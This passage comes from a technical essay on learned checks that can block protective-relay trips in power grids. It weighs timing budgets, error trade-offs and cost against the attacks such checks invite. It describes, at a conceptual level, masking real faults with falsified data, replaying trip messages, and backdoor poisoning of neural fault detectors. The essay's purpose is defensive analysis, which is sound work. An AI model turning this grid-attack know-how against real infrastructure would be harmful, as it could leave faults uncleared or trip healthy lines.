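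The objection is much stronger when the fallback is a shutdown. A process plant that takes hours to restart might lose a year's savings in a few unnecessary stops. The objection is also stronger when the benefit comes from operating close to the limit, as with a tank whose savings come from using the top half-metre. In that case, the operator could replace the valve that closes in 30 seconds with one that closes in 10, which would move the handover from 9.33 m to 9.73 m without making the monitor less strict.

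## Balancing speed, false trips and missed faults

The valve in the water tank had 30 seconds to close. On a high-voltage grid, the relay and the breaker together have about a tenth of a second to clear a fault, and a check uses up part of that time if the trip has to wait for its result. A check that takes longer can use more data and is usually more accurate, so a designer has to choose its speed and error rates together.

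### From the fault to the end of the current

The time allowed to clear a fault runs from the start of the fault until the breaker has stopped the current. NESO's *The Grid Code* (2025), the technical rulebook of Britain's electricity system operator, sets the shortest clearance times that a connection agreement may require: 80 ms at 400 kV, 100 ms at 275 kV and 120 ms at 132 kV and below. The chance that a fault outlasts the agreed time must be below 2 per cent.

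The first delay in clearing a fault comes from measurement, because most relays need about one cycle of data (20 ms on a 50 Hz grid) to estimate the size and phase of a sine wave. *Speed of Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Kasztenny and colleagues, 2014) gives the usual operating time of a relay as 1 to 1.5 cycles. A differential relay must also receive the measurement of current from the far end of the line, which takes about 1 ms over a direct fibre and a quarter to half a cycle over a network. The breaker then needs about two cycles to separate its contacts and extinguish the arc.

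The table adds these figures up for a 50 Hz grid.

| Stage | Fast equipment | Slow equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Relay measurement and pickup | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Link to the far end | 1 ms | 10 ms |
| Breaker | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Total without a check | 61 ms | 80 ms |
| Time left at 400 kV | 19 ms | 0 ms |
| Time left at 132 kV and below | 59 ms | 40 ms |

Slow equipment on a 400 kV line leaves no time for a check. Some newer relays respond to the first transients of a fault instead of waiting for a full cycle. According to *Line protective relays suitable for systems with a high penetration*, they routinely trip in 1 to 5 ms and have been in service since 2017. They would leave more time for a check, but one that took several milliseconds would cancel much of the speed advantage the utility had paid for.

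The grid also limits how long clearing a fault can take. During a nearby short circuit, a generator cannot deliver most of its power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up. If the fault lasts longer than the critical fault clearing time, the generator falls out of step with the rest of the grid. ENTSO-E's *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), from the association of Europe's transmission operators, works through an example with a 500 MVA generator. The critical time is 203 ms on a strong grid and 127 ms on a weak one. Some operators keep a margin of 50 ms, which leaves 77 ms on the weak grid. The slow equipment in the table would take longer than that even without a check.

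Faster clearance also lets a stability-limited line carry more power. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 1976 calculation that clearing faults one cycle sooner allowed one line to carry another 250 MW, or about 15 MW per millisecond.

However, saving a few milliseconds at the relay does not always stop the current sooner, because an AC breaker can interrupt the current only as it passes through zero. In the IET's *The impact of line protection operate time on circuit breaker wear* (2022), Sinisa Zubic of the manufacturer Hitachi Energy argues that faster relays therefore do not directly shorten the time to clear a fault. Zubic adds that a trip within the first half-cycle can strain the breaker, since the fault current may still contain a large direct-current component.

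A check's delay still adds to the average time taken to clear a fault. On a 50 Hz grid the current passes through zero about every 10 ms. If faults start at random moments, a 6 ms delay makes the breaker miss a zero crossing 60 per cent of the time, and each miss adds 10 ms, so the delay adds 6 ms on average. Where the time limit is tight, a designer should allow for the full 10 ms.

### How long the microgrid check takes

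The microgrid check's AC window extends 5 ms past pickup, yet Saber and colleagues measured a decision only about 1.2 ms after pickup. If the check uses the window as described, the delay is

5 ms of data + 1.2 ms of computing = 6.2 ms

The hardware test ran at 1,000 samples a second, so only one new sample could have arrived in 1.2 ms. Perhaps timing started when the window was complete. Or the window in the hardware test may have ended sooner, in which case the accuracy figures are for a different check from the one Saber and colleagues timed. They do not explain the difference. The DC check needs 2 ms of later data, so its delay would be about 3.2 ms if its computing also takes 1.2 ms.

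A delay of 6.2 ms would use about a third of the time left at 400 kV with fast equipment, and it would fit easily at 132 kV and below. It would have reduced the capacity of the line in the 1976 calculation by about 93 MW. For a microgrid the delay is probably acceptable, although Saber and colleagues point out that fast clearance matters more where there are few heavy rotating machines. The delay also weakens their comparison of their check, which they say responds in under 2 ms, with an earlier method that takes up to 10 ms. The real gap may be much smaller.

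Saber and colleagues also argue that the check does not compromise the relay's speed because the two run in parallel. Parallel running does not remove the delay if the trip needs both answers:

time of trip = the later of (relay ready, check ready)

If the relay picks up 20 ms after the fault and the check finishes 6.2 ms later, the breaker receives its command at 26.2 ms. Running the check continuously, instead of starting it when the relay picks up, could save some of the computing time but not the 5 ms spent waiting for later samples.

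A shorter window reduces the wait but usually contains less information. PAC World's *Lessons Learned* calls this the traditional trade-off in protection but says it does not necessarily hold where inverters supply most of the fault current. A check in a microgrid might therefore lose little by deciding sooner. Saber and colleagues report results for only one AC window length, but designers could test this by training the same network on windows that end 1, 2, 3 and 5 ms after pickup and comparing the number of wrongful blocks.

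*Latency-Aware Deep Learning Benchmark for Real-Time Cyber-Physical Attack and Fault Classification* (Abukhousa, Zonouz and Meliopoulos, 2026) reports a similar gap between two timings for eight neural networks, tested on simulated faults and attacks from a microgrid with many inverters. On average, the networks chose the right class within 3.4 to 14.8 ms of the start of an event, but computing an answer took 57 to 89 ms. Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that the networks are not yet ready for primary protection.

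The timings come from a shared cloud computer, so a smaller network on dedicated hardware should be much faster, as the 1.2 ms in the microgrid test suggests. Part of the delay would remain because the networks' raw outputs jumped between classes, and the researchers smoothed them by averaging over one cycle centred on each sample. That average requires 8.3 ms of later data, so the fastest network's output, timestamped 3.4 ms after the event, is not available until at least 11.7 ms after it. Computing adds 57.2 ms, for a total of about 69 ms, by which time a fast relay and breaker would already have cleared the fault.

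### When no answer arrives in time

A check can be late because its processor is busy or some of its data did not arrive. The design therefore needs a time limit and a default action, either to trip the breaker or to hold it closed.

If the independent check gives no answer, the relay must either trip, which is a false trip if the event is an attack, or hold, which is a missed trip if the fault is real. If a missed trip costs 20 times as much as a false one, holding is better only when attacks that reach pickup outnumber real faults by more than 20 to 1. The default on almost any line should therefore be to trip.

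The table shows the microgrid check's AC results under both defaults, assuming that a random 1 per cent of its answers arrive too late.

| Situation | Needed trips blocked | Attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in time | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% late, default is to trip | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 1% late, default is to hold | 1.5% | 1.7% |

Holding triples the number of blocked trips. Tripping lets more attacks through, and an attacker who could slow the check down might use this to get past it. The device should record every late answer so that engineers notice if late answers become more common.

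A compromise is to hold the trip for a fixed time and then trip if the relay still detects a fault. The disturbance detectors in commercial differential relays already work this way, with a delay of two cycles. This avoids a permanent block, but a fault stays on the line longer whenever the check's result is late.

The time limit has to allow for the check's slowest answer in normal operation, not just its average. In the pendulum experiment described earlier, the slowest exchange used almost all of the time available. Saber and colleagues ran the check and the relay logic on the same processor core, a realistic arrangement, but they report one approximate time and no worst case. With a limit of 8 ms, a check that normally answers after 6.2 ms would have 1.8 ms to spare.

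The same default can apply when a check returns a result in time but with low confidence. The system that Abukhousa and colleagues tested abstains when its confidence is below 60 per cent. It correctly abstained on a fault outside the zone it had been trained on, but it also abstained on 2.4 to 10.6 per cent of all samples in the longer test, depending on the network. Uncertain results could therefore be more common than late ones, and holding the breaker closed for all of them would be dangerous if many occurred during real faults.

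### Similar scores, different missed-trip rates

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors and showed that the usual measures of accuracy can hide large differences in how often a detector misses faults. These detectors look for faults themselves rather than reviewing a relay's decision. But if a relay had to wait for such a detector's confirmation, a fault that the detector missed would become a wrongful block.

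Oelhaf and colleagues used 9,022 simulated one-second episodes, each containing one fault, on a 90 kV line with two circuits. The detectors received voltages and currents from eight relay locations. Every 2.5 ms, they checked the latest 20 ms of data, called a window, for a fault. The researchers kept all the windows from one episode together when they divided the data, so no detector was tested on windows that nearly matched its training examples.

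Three of the detectors were learned. One was a boosted tree, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Its inputs were 304 quantities calculated from the waveforms. Logistic regression used a weighted sum of the same quantities, and a convolutional network took the raw waveforms as input. A fourth detector, included for reference, measured only the imbalance between the three phases.

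Each detector gives a window a score and indicates a fault if the score reaches a threshold. Oelhaf and colleagues used separate validation data to choose the threshold that missed the fewest fault windows while falsely indicating a fault in at most one in 1,000 fault-free windows. The same limit on false indications applied to every detector.

| Detector | Aggregate score | Missed, first fault window | Missed, later fault windows | 95% of first detections within |
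|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted tree | 0.99999 | 2.1% | 0.007% | 2.4 ms |
| Convolutional network | 0.99970 | 10.8% | 0.008% | 3.0 ms |
| Logistic regression | 0.99931 | 29.3% | 1.99% | 14.0 ms |
| Imbalance detector | 0.96966 | 99.97% | 38.3% | 20.7 ms |

The aggregate score in the table is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fault window above a randomly chosen fault-free one. All three learned detectors exceed 0.999, and the boosted tree leads logistic regression by only 0.0007. Yet logistic regression misses about 280 times as many of the later fault windows as the boosted tree does. The aggregate score covers every threshold, but protection uses only one, near the strict end, where the two detectors differ most.

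The convolutional network misses 10.8 per cent of first fault windows, which contain at most 2.5 ms of the fault, but only 0.008 per cent of later ones. The difference gives a rough idea of how much waiting helps, although a check usually starts with more information than the first window contains, because some of the fault is already in the data by the time the relay picks up. Still, the figures suggest that requiring an answer a few milliseconds sooner could greatly increase wrongful blocks.

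A detector can also indicate a fault and then stop indicating it while the fault is still present. Logistic regression did this in 11.1 per cent of the episodes it had detected, and the boosted tree did so in 0.31 per cent. This would be a problem for a trip circuit that needs a steady signal, although the two detectors have similar median detection times (1.8 and 1.3 ms).

The imbalance detector missed 98.6 per cent of the windows with faults on all three phases, because such faults are nearly balanced. Oelhaf and colleagues describe it as a limited reference, not a complete protective function, so its results do not show that learned detectors are better than commercial relays.

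Their results for weak faults are also limited. Misses were most common at high fault resistance, but the highest resistance in the data was 10 ohms, compared with 200 ohms in the microgrid study. The detectors were therefore barely tested on the kind of fault that the microgrid check was most likely to block.

### Errors per window and errors per event

A small error rate per window can add up to frequent false indications. After the fault had ended, the boosted tree wrongly indicated a fault in 0.138 per cent of windows, but 11.3 per cent of episodes contained at least one such error. The other detectors had window error rates between 0.12 and 0.16 per cent, and the share of episodes with at least one error was 12.7 per cent for the convolutional network, 16.8 per cent for logistic regression and 19.1 per cent for the imbalance detector.

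The number of windows explains most of the gap. Judging by the size of the validation sets, each episode had about 295 windows without a fault. Over all of these, before and after the fault, the boosted tree's error rate was 0.079 per cent. If the errors were independent, the share of episodes with at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.00079)²⁹⁵ ≈ 21 per cent

The actual share is about half that because the errors cluster. An average episode has 295 × 0.00079 ≈ 0.23 false windows. If about 11.3 per cent of episodes contain all the false windows, each affected episode has about two on average. The false windows occur mainly after the breaker has opened, which suggests that the remaining transients cause them.

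If most false indications last for only one or two windows, requiring an indication in three consecutive windows would remove many of them and delay a real detection by 5 ms. Oelhaf and colleagues mention such a rule as an extension but did not test it.

A detector that misses one window of a fault can still recognise the next. Logistic regression missed 1.99 per cent of the later fault windows but detected all but 0.23 per cent of faults within 40 ms. The boosted tree and the convolutional network detected every fault within that time. For a detector that can trip on a single window, the rate per window therefore understates false trips and overstates missed faults.

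The appropriate unit depends on what the check is allowed to do. A blocking check makes one decision for each pickup, so its errors should be counted per event, as Saber and colleagues did. A false indication at any other time has no effect, because there is no trip request then. The 11 to 19 per cent is therefore not a false-trip rate for a relay supervised by one of these detectors.

A check that can trip the breaker on its own has to be right all the time. At one decision every 2.5 ms, it examines about 12.6 billion windows a year, so even with an error rate of one in a billion it would misjudge about 13 of them. In *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026), the same research group had already warned against treating window error rates as false-trip rates. A neural network in that study wrongly reported a fault in 3 of 117,286 pre-fault windows,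 or 0.0026 per cent, but the group explains that this is not the probability of a false trip, partly because the test included no pickup or trip logic.

### Tightening the budget for false indications

If false indications in one out of nine episodes are too many for a utility, it can raise the threshold. Oelhaf and colleagues repeated the selection with stricter budgets, and the table shows the results for the boosted tree.

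| Budget for false windows | Threshold | False windows in the test | Missed fault windows | Episodes with a false indication after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.079% | 0.007% | 11.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.017% | 0.195% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.001% | 1.575% | 0.2% |

Moving from the loosest budget to the strictest cuts the share of episodes with a false indication by a factor of about 56 but makes missed fault windows 225 times as common. The trade-off is worse in the first tightening, which reduces the affected episodes by a factor of seven and increases the misses by a factor of 28. The next tightening changes both by a factor of about eight.

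The best detector also depends on how many false indications a utility can accept. At a false-indication rate of one in 10,000, the convolutional network misses 0.039 per cent of fault windows, a fifth as many as the boosted tree. At one in 100,000, it misses 3.13 per cent, about twice as many as the tree. A utility should therefore set its acceptable rate before it compares detectors.

A threshold that meets the budget on one set of data may exceed it on another. Thresholds set for the main budget of one in 1,000 exceeded it in 17 of 60 combinations of detector and test data, by a factor of up to 1.9. At one in 10,000, even the boosted tree's average exceeded the budget (0.017 per cent against 0.01). The strictest thresholds rest on very little evidence, because they allowed at most three false windows in a validation set of about 320,000.

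The false-indication figures could also be too favourable. Every episode contained a fault, so Oelhaf and colleagues could count errors only before and after faults. They had no recordings of transformers being energised or of other harmless switching, which can produce sudden changes similar to those caused by faults. Their simulated measurements were perfectly synchronised, and the detection times exclude computing time.

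### When a blocking check does more good than harm

A blocking check is worthwhile if the false trips it prevents would cost more than the needed trips it blocks. Let A be the number of attacks that reach pickup in a given period and F the number of real faults that do. The check stops a share s of the attacks and wrongly blocks a share w of the faults. If a false trip costs 1 and a missed trip costs C, the check does more good than harm when

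sA > wCF, or A/F > wC/s

For the AC check in the microgrid study, s is 0.983 and w is 0.005. If a missed trip is 20 times as costly as a false one, then

A/F > 0.005 × 20 / 0.983 ≈ 0.10

In 1,000 real faults, the check would block five needed trips, which would do as much harm as 100 false trips. For the check to prevent 100 false trips, 102 attacks would have to reach pickup. The check is therefore worthwhile only if such attacks number more than about one for every ten real faults.

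| Cost of a missed trip, in false trips | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for every 197 faults |
| 5 | 1 for every 39 faults |
| 20 | 1 for every 10 faults |
| 100 | 1 for every 2 faults |
| 1,000 | 5 for every fault |

The result is equally sensitive to the rate of wrongful blocks. If noise or unfamiliar faults raised that rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the check would need four attacks for every ten faults to break even at a cost ratio of 20. The 0.5 per cent probably comes from a single blocked fault in the test, so the true rate is uncertain.

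The delay adds a small cost to every real fault, including those the check confirms. If that cost is d, the condition becomes

A/F > (wC + d)/s

If d is a hundredth of the harm from a false trip, the requirement at a cost ratio of 20 rises from 0.102 to 0.112. The delay matters more when wrongful blocks do little harm or are rare.

The field records contain no confirmed case of falsified relay measurements, so one attack for every ten faults is far more than they suggest. A check that recognised false trips from any cause would have more false trips to prevent. If 94 per cent of the misoperations that NERC counted in 2024 were false trips, as in the older North American study, there was about one false trip for every 18 correct operations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that most misoperations involve line protection, so the comparison is relevant to this type of relay.

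At a cost ratio of 20, even a check that stopped 98.3 per cent of all false trips and wrongly blocked 0.5 per cent of needed ones would increase the total cost. It would reduce the total only if a missed trip cost less than about 11 times as much as a false one. The existing check is also unlikely to stop so many false trips. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC attributed 38 of its 53 misoperations to wrong settings, relay failures and mistakes staff left behind after working on the equipment. Saber and colleagues did not train their network on any of these.

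A better argument for the check is that an attack may do much more harm than an ordinary false trip. An attacker can choose the line and the moment, and Saber and colleagues warn that attacks on several relays in succession could shut down a microgrid. If each attack did as much harm as 50 ordinary false trips, one attack for every 490 faults would justify the check at a cost ratio of 20. That estimate might be reasonable for a military base or hospital with its own microgrid, but it is harder to defend for an ordinary line in a strong grid.

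The operator could also let the check block trips only after a separate system has detected an intruder on the communication network. While the check was active, attacks would be much more common relative to faults, and at other times the check could not block a needed trip. However, it would give no protection against an undetected intruder.

### What working backup changes

The calculation so far treats every wrongful block as a missed trip that costs 20. Saber and colleagues expect backup protection to clear these faults later. If backup clears a share b of them, and each delayed clearance costs S, the average cost of a wrongful block is

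C = bS + 20(1 − b)

The costs in the table are invented, again in units of one false trip.

| Blocked faults that backup clears | Cost of a delayed clearance | Average cost of a wrongful block | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 1 for every 10 faults |
| 50% | 2 | 11 | 1 for every 18 faults |
| 90% | 2 | 3.8 | 1 for every 52 faults |
| 99% | 2 | 2.2 | 1 for every 90 faults |
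| 90% | 10 | 11 | 1 for every 18 faults |

Reliable backup can reduce the number of attacks needed by up to a factor of nine. But if the penalty for a delayed clearance is 10 instead of 2, backup that works 90% of the time is worth no more than cheap backup that works half the time.

The harm a delay causes depends on the fault. In Britain, NESO requires backup protection on newer generator connections to clear faults within 300 ms, while backup protection on older connections in England and Wales may take 800 ms. At the same current, a fault lasting 300 ms releases 3.75 times as much heat as one lasting 80 ms, and a fault lasting 800 ms releases ten times as much. Atienza and Moxley warn in *Improving Breaker Failure Clearing Times* that new power stations are raising fault currents at important substations, so slow clearance after a breaker failure may heat equipment beyond its thermal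 limits.

A delay of 300 ms would also exceed the critical time of 203 ms in ENTSO-E's example, so a severe fault near that generator could push it out of step. Weak faults are less dangerous. A fault resistance of 5 ohms raises the critical time in the same example to 338 ms. This favours the microgrid check, because most of the faults it wrongly blocked had high impedance. But ENTSO-E's analysis covers only generators that rotate in step with the grid, so a microgrid fed by inverters needs its own study.

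The value of b must also come from the faults that the check is likely to block, not from all faults. A backup function might clear 99 per cent of all faults but only half of the high-impedance ones. If those are the faults that the check is likely to block, the second row of the table applies, not the fourth.

The check's wiring can reduce b to zero. Saber and colleagues refer to backup functions inside the differential relay, and NESO allows backup in the same devices where a connection has two independent main protections. These backup functions can still trip the breaker if the check blocks only the differential function, but not if it blocks the relay's common output. They therefore need a path to the breaker that bypasses the check.

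Breaker-failure protection would not help either. It opens neighbouring breakers when a breaker has received a trip command but current is still flowing through it. NESO requires it to clear the fault within another 200 ms. A wrongful block prevents the trip command, so breaker-failure protection never starts, and the fault remains until a slower backup function detects it.

NESO also sets a dependability target, which requires protection to trip the right breakers for at least 99 per cent of faults. A check that wrongly blocked 0.5 per cent of needed trips would use up half of the permitted failures, before counting any failure of the relay, its wiring or the breaker.

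## Attacks that exploit the check

An attacker on a relay's communication link can already trip a healthy line. If a check can block trips, the attacker can also make a real fault look like an attack, so that the check stops the trip and the fault stays on the line until backup protection clears it. The break-even calculations above include only accidental wrongful blocks, but an attacker could cause one deliberately on an important line.

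### A real fault with false data

Without a check, an attacker who wants a fault to persist has to hide it from the relay by keeping the differential current below the relay's limit. With a blocking check, the attacker can let the relay pick up normally and only has to make the check reject the readings, which an obvious forgery might do better than a careful one.

The weakness arises because a real fault and false data can occur together, while a two-class check has to choose between them.

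| State of the line | Remote readings | Correct action | Probable result with a two-class check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Genuine | Trip | The relay trips |
| Healthy | Falsified | Block | The check blocks the trip |
| Fault | Falsified | Trip | Unknown, but the answer "attack" leaves the fault connected |

Saber and colleagues trained and tested their network on faults with genuine readings and on attacks against a healthy line. They do not describe any attack that coincided with a fault, so their accuracy figures do not cover the last row of the table.

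The attacker also controls half of the network's input, because three of its six AC channels carry the remote currents. A check that used only the local current would avoid this, but it was about nine percentage points less accurate on the AC line in the earlier comparison.

### Laboratory attacks on digital relays

Tests on commercial equipment show that an attacker can exploit a relay's own data checks. *Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi, 2026) describes attacks on a distance relay in a laboratory version of a digital substation. One industrial device digitised the currents and voltages of a simulated line and sent them over a local network to a second device, which acted as the relay. The attacker had access to that network.

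| What the attacker falsified | What the relay did |
|---|---|
| Measurements, to imitate a nearby short circuit | Tripped a healthy line without raising an alarm |
| Measurements, to imitate normal load during a real short circuit | Did not trip |
| A second stream of measurements that conflicted with the first | Raised alarms and blocked its own protection |
| The time signal | Logged errors, blocked its own protection and did not trip for a real fault |

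In the last two tests, the attacker stopped the relay from acting by making its data unreliable, without having to fake the state of the line. The relay's designers had programmed it not to act on unreliable data. When the two streams conflicted, all three of the relay's distance zones were inactive within about 4 ms of the first alarm. A learned check that blocks trips whenever it flags possible tampering could leave a line unprotected in the same way.

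Mishchenko and colleagues say that most of the attacks raised no alarms, but the relay logged alarms in both blocking tests. An operator would know that the protection was out of service and could disconnect the line or arrange other protection, though not in time for a fault a few seconds later.

The tests involved one relay, with no learned check and no backup protection. They show that the weakness exists in commercial equipment, but not how much damage it would cause in a complete substation. They also confirm that local readings are not safe when sent over a substation's network.

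A check on the relay's decisions cannot stop a trip command that did not come from the relay. In *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation*, Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025) opened a breaker on a healthy line by resending an old trip message. The standard messages that carry measurements and trip commands in digital substations have no built-in authentication, so the receiving device could not verify the trip message's sender.

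### Whether an attacker can be ready for a fault

Saber and colleagues left out attacks that stop a relay from operating during a real fault, reasoning that spare communication links offer some protection and that such an attack is hard to time.

Spare links help when a link fails, but they may not help when a link delivers false data, because it still appears to be working. Detecting a problem also does not ensure that a relay will clear a fault. In the laboratory, the relay detected the bad time signal and then stopped protecting the line.

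The timing argument conflicts with *Unmasking Covert Intrusions*, an earlier paper with the same lead author as the microgrid study. According to that paper, the attacker does not need to predict the fault, because malicious software already in place can respond to the first signs of a fault before the relay confirms it, or an accomplice can cause one. The paper also cites an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which an adversary tampers with relay settings before physically attacking the lines.

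An attacker could also simply wait. Suppose a line has one fault a year on average, and the attacker stays undetected for 30 days. The chance of at least one fault in that time is

1 − e^(−30/365) ≈ 8 per cent

If the attacker has access to 50 such lines and their faults are independent, it is

1 − e^(−50 × 30/365) ≈ 98 per cent

The timing argument is therefore reasonable if the attacker wants to damage one particular line, but weak if the attacker would accept a fault on any line. Saber and colleagues could still reply that a false trip is a much easier way to cause an outage, and that backup protection usually limits the damage from a masked fault.

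Some attackers have nevertheless targeted protective functions. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* cites Industroyer, malware from 2016 that attacked protective relays. The clearest case is Triton, malware that attackers installed in 2017 on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous, and Triton let the attackers reprogram them. FireEye, a security company that investigated the incident, later reported that the attackers had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the safety system's engineering workstation. This contradicts the idea that attackers want to leave quickly.

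FireEye found that the controllers shut the plant down after the code in their redundant processors failed a validation check. It concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident. The shutdown interrupted production but exposed the intrusion. If the default after a failed check had been to keep the plant running, the attackers might have kept control of the safety system.

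### Detecting a masked fault

A blocking check never runs if the attacker hides the fault completely, so the detector in *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* runs continuously. It calculates the expected local voltage from the two current readings and its model of the healthy line, then compares it with the measured voltage. A forged reading would pass only if it fit the fault's position and resistance, which an attacker usually does not know.

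The researchers tested the detector in a simulated transmission grid, using 5,346 masked faults on a 100 km line and 5,000 ordinary faults on neighbouring lines. The physical model alone detected 99.72 per cent of the masked faults, but it also reacted to 14.55 per cent of the faults on neighbouring lines. They therefore added a neural network that uses only local voltages and currents to decide whether the fault is on the protected line. In training, they penalised mistaking a neighbouring fault for a masked one ten times as heavily as missing an attack.

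Together, the two stages detected 99.69 per cent of the masked faults, all within one and a half cycles, with no false alarms. The missed faults had very high resistance and were near the far end of the line. For example, the physical model detected one type of 300-ohm fault at 80 per cent of the line's length but not at 90 per cent.

False alarms matter a great deal because the researchers propose that the detector could trip the line directly. The detector made no errors on the roughly 1,500 neighbouring faults in the test set, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.2 per cent. The second stage was trained only on faults, either on the line or next to it, so false data on a healthy line might trigger the first stage and give the second an input unlike any in its training. That case would need testing, because a detector added to catch hidden faults could otherwise give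 attackers another way to cause false trips.

### Attacks that were not in the training data

A detector can be nearly perfect on the attacks its designers anticipated and fail on others. The clearest evidence comes from state estimation (here, a control centre's estimate for a whole grid) rather than from relays. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained three kinds of detector on classical attacks, which use a model of the grid to calculate consistent false readings. They then tested the detectors on learned attacks, in which a neural network trained on past measurements produces the false readings.

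The table gives F1 scores for simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses. The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected, r, with the share of alarms that are correct, p:

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

| Detector | Classical attacks | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.00–0.68 |
| Boosted trees | 0.96–0.99 | 0.52–0.69 |

Even 0.69 is a poor result. The test sets held equal numbers of normal and attacked samples, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

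A much simpler test worked better. In the earlier busbar example, an estimator squared the adjustments that the readings needed and added them up, and a large sum indicated bad data. Learned attacks produce sums that are too small, because the neural network that generates the attacks reproduces the regular patterns in past measurements but not all of the random noise. On the 14-bus grid, the median sum was 40.2 for normal data and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the attacks. When Liu and colleagues added a lower limit to the usual upper limit, the test caught 89 to 99 per cent of the attacks without having been trained on any.

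The new test also raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of normal samples. At one estimate every five minutes, that would be about twelve false alarms a day. Detection fell to between 70 and 88 per cent when the measurement noise had a different pattern. Liu and colleagues do not consider attackers who adapt to the test.

Their results also suggest a limit to having a check abstain on unfamiliar events. Three standard anomaly detectors, trained only on normal data, flagged at most 6 per cent of the learned attacks, about the same as their false-alarm rate. These detectors look for unusual readings, but the false readings were closer to the average than genuine ones.

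These numbers do not carry over directly to a relay check, which examines a few milliseconds of current rather than a snapshot of the whole grid. But Saber and colleagues drew their training and test attacks at random from the same set. Their check blocked 98.3 per cent of attacks similar to those it was trained on, and it could perform much worse on new kinds.

### Tampering with the training data

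An attacker who can alter the training data can build a weakness into the check before anyone installs it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small signal, called a trigger, to some training examples and labels them falsely. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker chose.

*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2022) is an early demonstration of such an attack, on a simulated 68-bus grid. The networks it attacked identified which of 86 lines had a fault, or whether the grid was normal, but did not control a relay. With 10 per cent of the training data altered (about 130 examples), a trigger that changed only one input value produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 98.4 per cent of the time on average.

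| Type of model | Loss of accuracy on ordinary data |
|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 0.04 percentage points |
| Convolutional neural network | 1.81 percentage points |
| Support vector machine | 9.31 percentage points |

An acceptance test on ordinary data would probably have exposed the support vector machine but not the fully connected network. The attacker could also have chosen "normal" as the false output, although the main experiments used the location of one line.

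In 2025 Saber, Farag and colleagues applied the idea to protection in a paper in *IEEE Transactions on Instrumentation and Measurement* on Trojan (backdoor) attacks. The detectors they attacked, like the microgrid check, are meant to recognise false data. Three of the four researchers also worked on the microgrid study, but that study does not test whether its own check contains hidden triggers.

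The data for a relay check come from simulations, so an attacker would need access to the simulation files, the training computer or the supplier that delivers the finished network. If all 32 AC relays share one network, as in the microgrid study, a single backdoor would affect every one of them. A utility can reduce the risk by keeping signed copies of the data and trained network and having a separate team generate the test data. Neither measure would reveal a trigger that the supplier had built in from the start, since nobody would know what to test for.

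### Changing the detector regularly

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Finding such an input is easier if the attacker knows the network and has time to study it. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) therefore replace a single detector with a changing pool. They make several altered copies of one network, retrain each on different data and combine their outputs by voting. The operator replaces the pool before an attacker has time to learn it.

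In simulations of state estimation, again not of relays, the pool reached up to 94.2 per cent accuracy against adversarial inputs. Accuracy rose above 99 per cent when the operator also changed the electrical properties of some lines, so that the attacker's model of the grid was out of date. Combining the two methods required fewer networks but made the grid slightly more expensive to run.

This defence is harder to use in relays. Five networks run one after another would take 6 ms if each took the 1.2 ms measured for the microgrid check. Engineers would have to test and approve every new pool, and changing the lines' electrical properties would disrupt distance relays, whose settings depend on them. Tampering with the data for the original network might also affect every copy. The method looks much more practical for a control centre with minutes to spare.

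### Authenticating the measurements

Authentication prevents tampering on the link rather than detecting it afterwards. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check the code. An attacker without the key cannot change a reading and produce a matching code. If the keys stayed secret, authentication would stop most of the attacks that the microgrid check is meant to detect.

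Speed is one difficulty, because measurements in the testbed that Herath and colleagues built arrive 4,800 times a second, which leaves about 0.2 ms to verify each one. They used a rule-based intrusion detector instead. It reported a resent trip message in under 0.5 ms, well within the 6 ms that the attacked device took to operate the breaker, but it cannot detect forged messages that follow the protocol's rules.

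Authentication also leaves some attacks possible. A compromised measuring device would attach valid codes to false readings, and a falsified GPS signal could corrupt the timing before the sender calculates the code. An attacker without the key could still damage messages so that their codes no longer match. If the relay then blocked all its protection, the attack would have the same result as the one in the laboratory. When a code doesn't match, the relay should disable only the functions that need the remote data and keep its local backup functions running.

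### Limits that training cannot change

A designer can add a fixed rule outside the network that prevents the network from blocking certain trips. For example, if a line never carries more than 0.30 kA of load, the rule could let the relay trip whenever it picks up and the local current is above 0.35 kA, regardless of the network's output. In the first worked example of an internal fault, the local current was 0.40 kA, so the relay would trip even if an attacker had falsified the remote reading or poisoned the training data.

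The rule does not help with weak faults. In another example, a branch diverted 0.11 kA into the ground, but the local current stayed at 0.20 kA, so the network could still block the trip. The rule also weakens the defence against false trips, because a fault on a neighbouring line can raise the local current above 0.35 kA. An attacker who falsified the remote reading at that moment could trip the healthy line. Raising the limit would reduce this risk, but the network could then wrongly block the trip for more real faults.

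### Allowing a delay but never a veto

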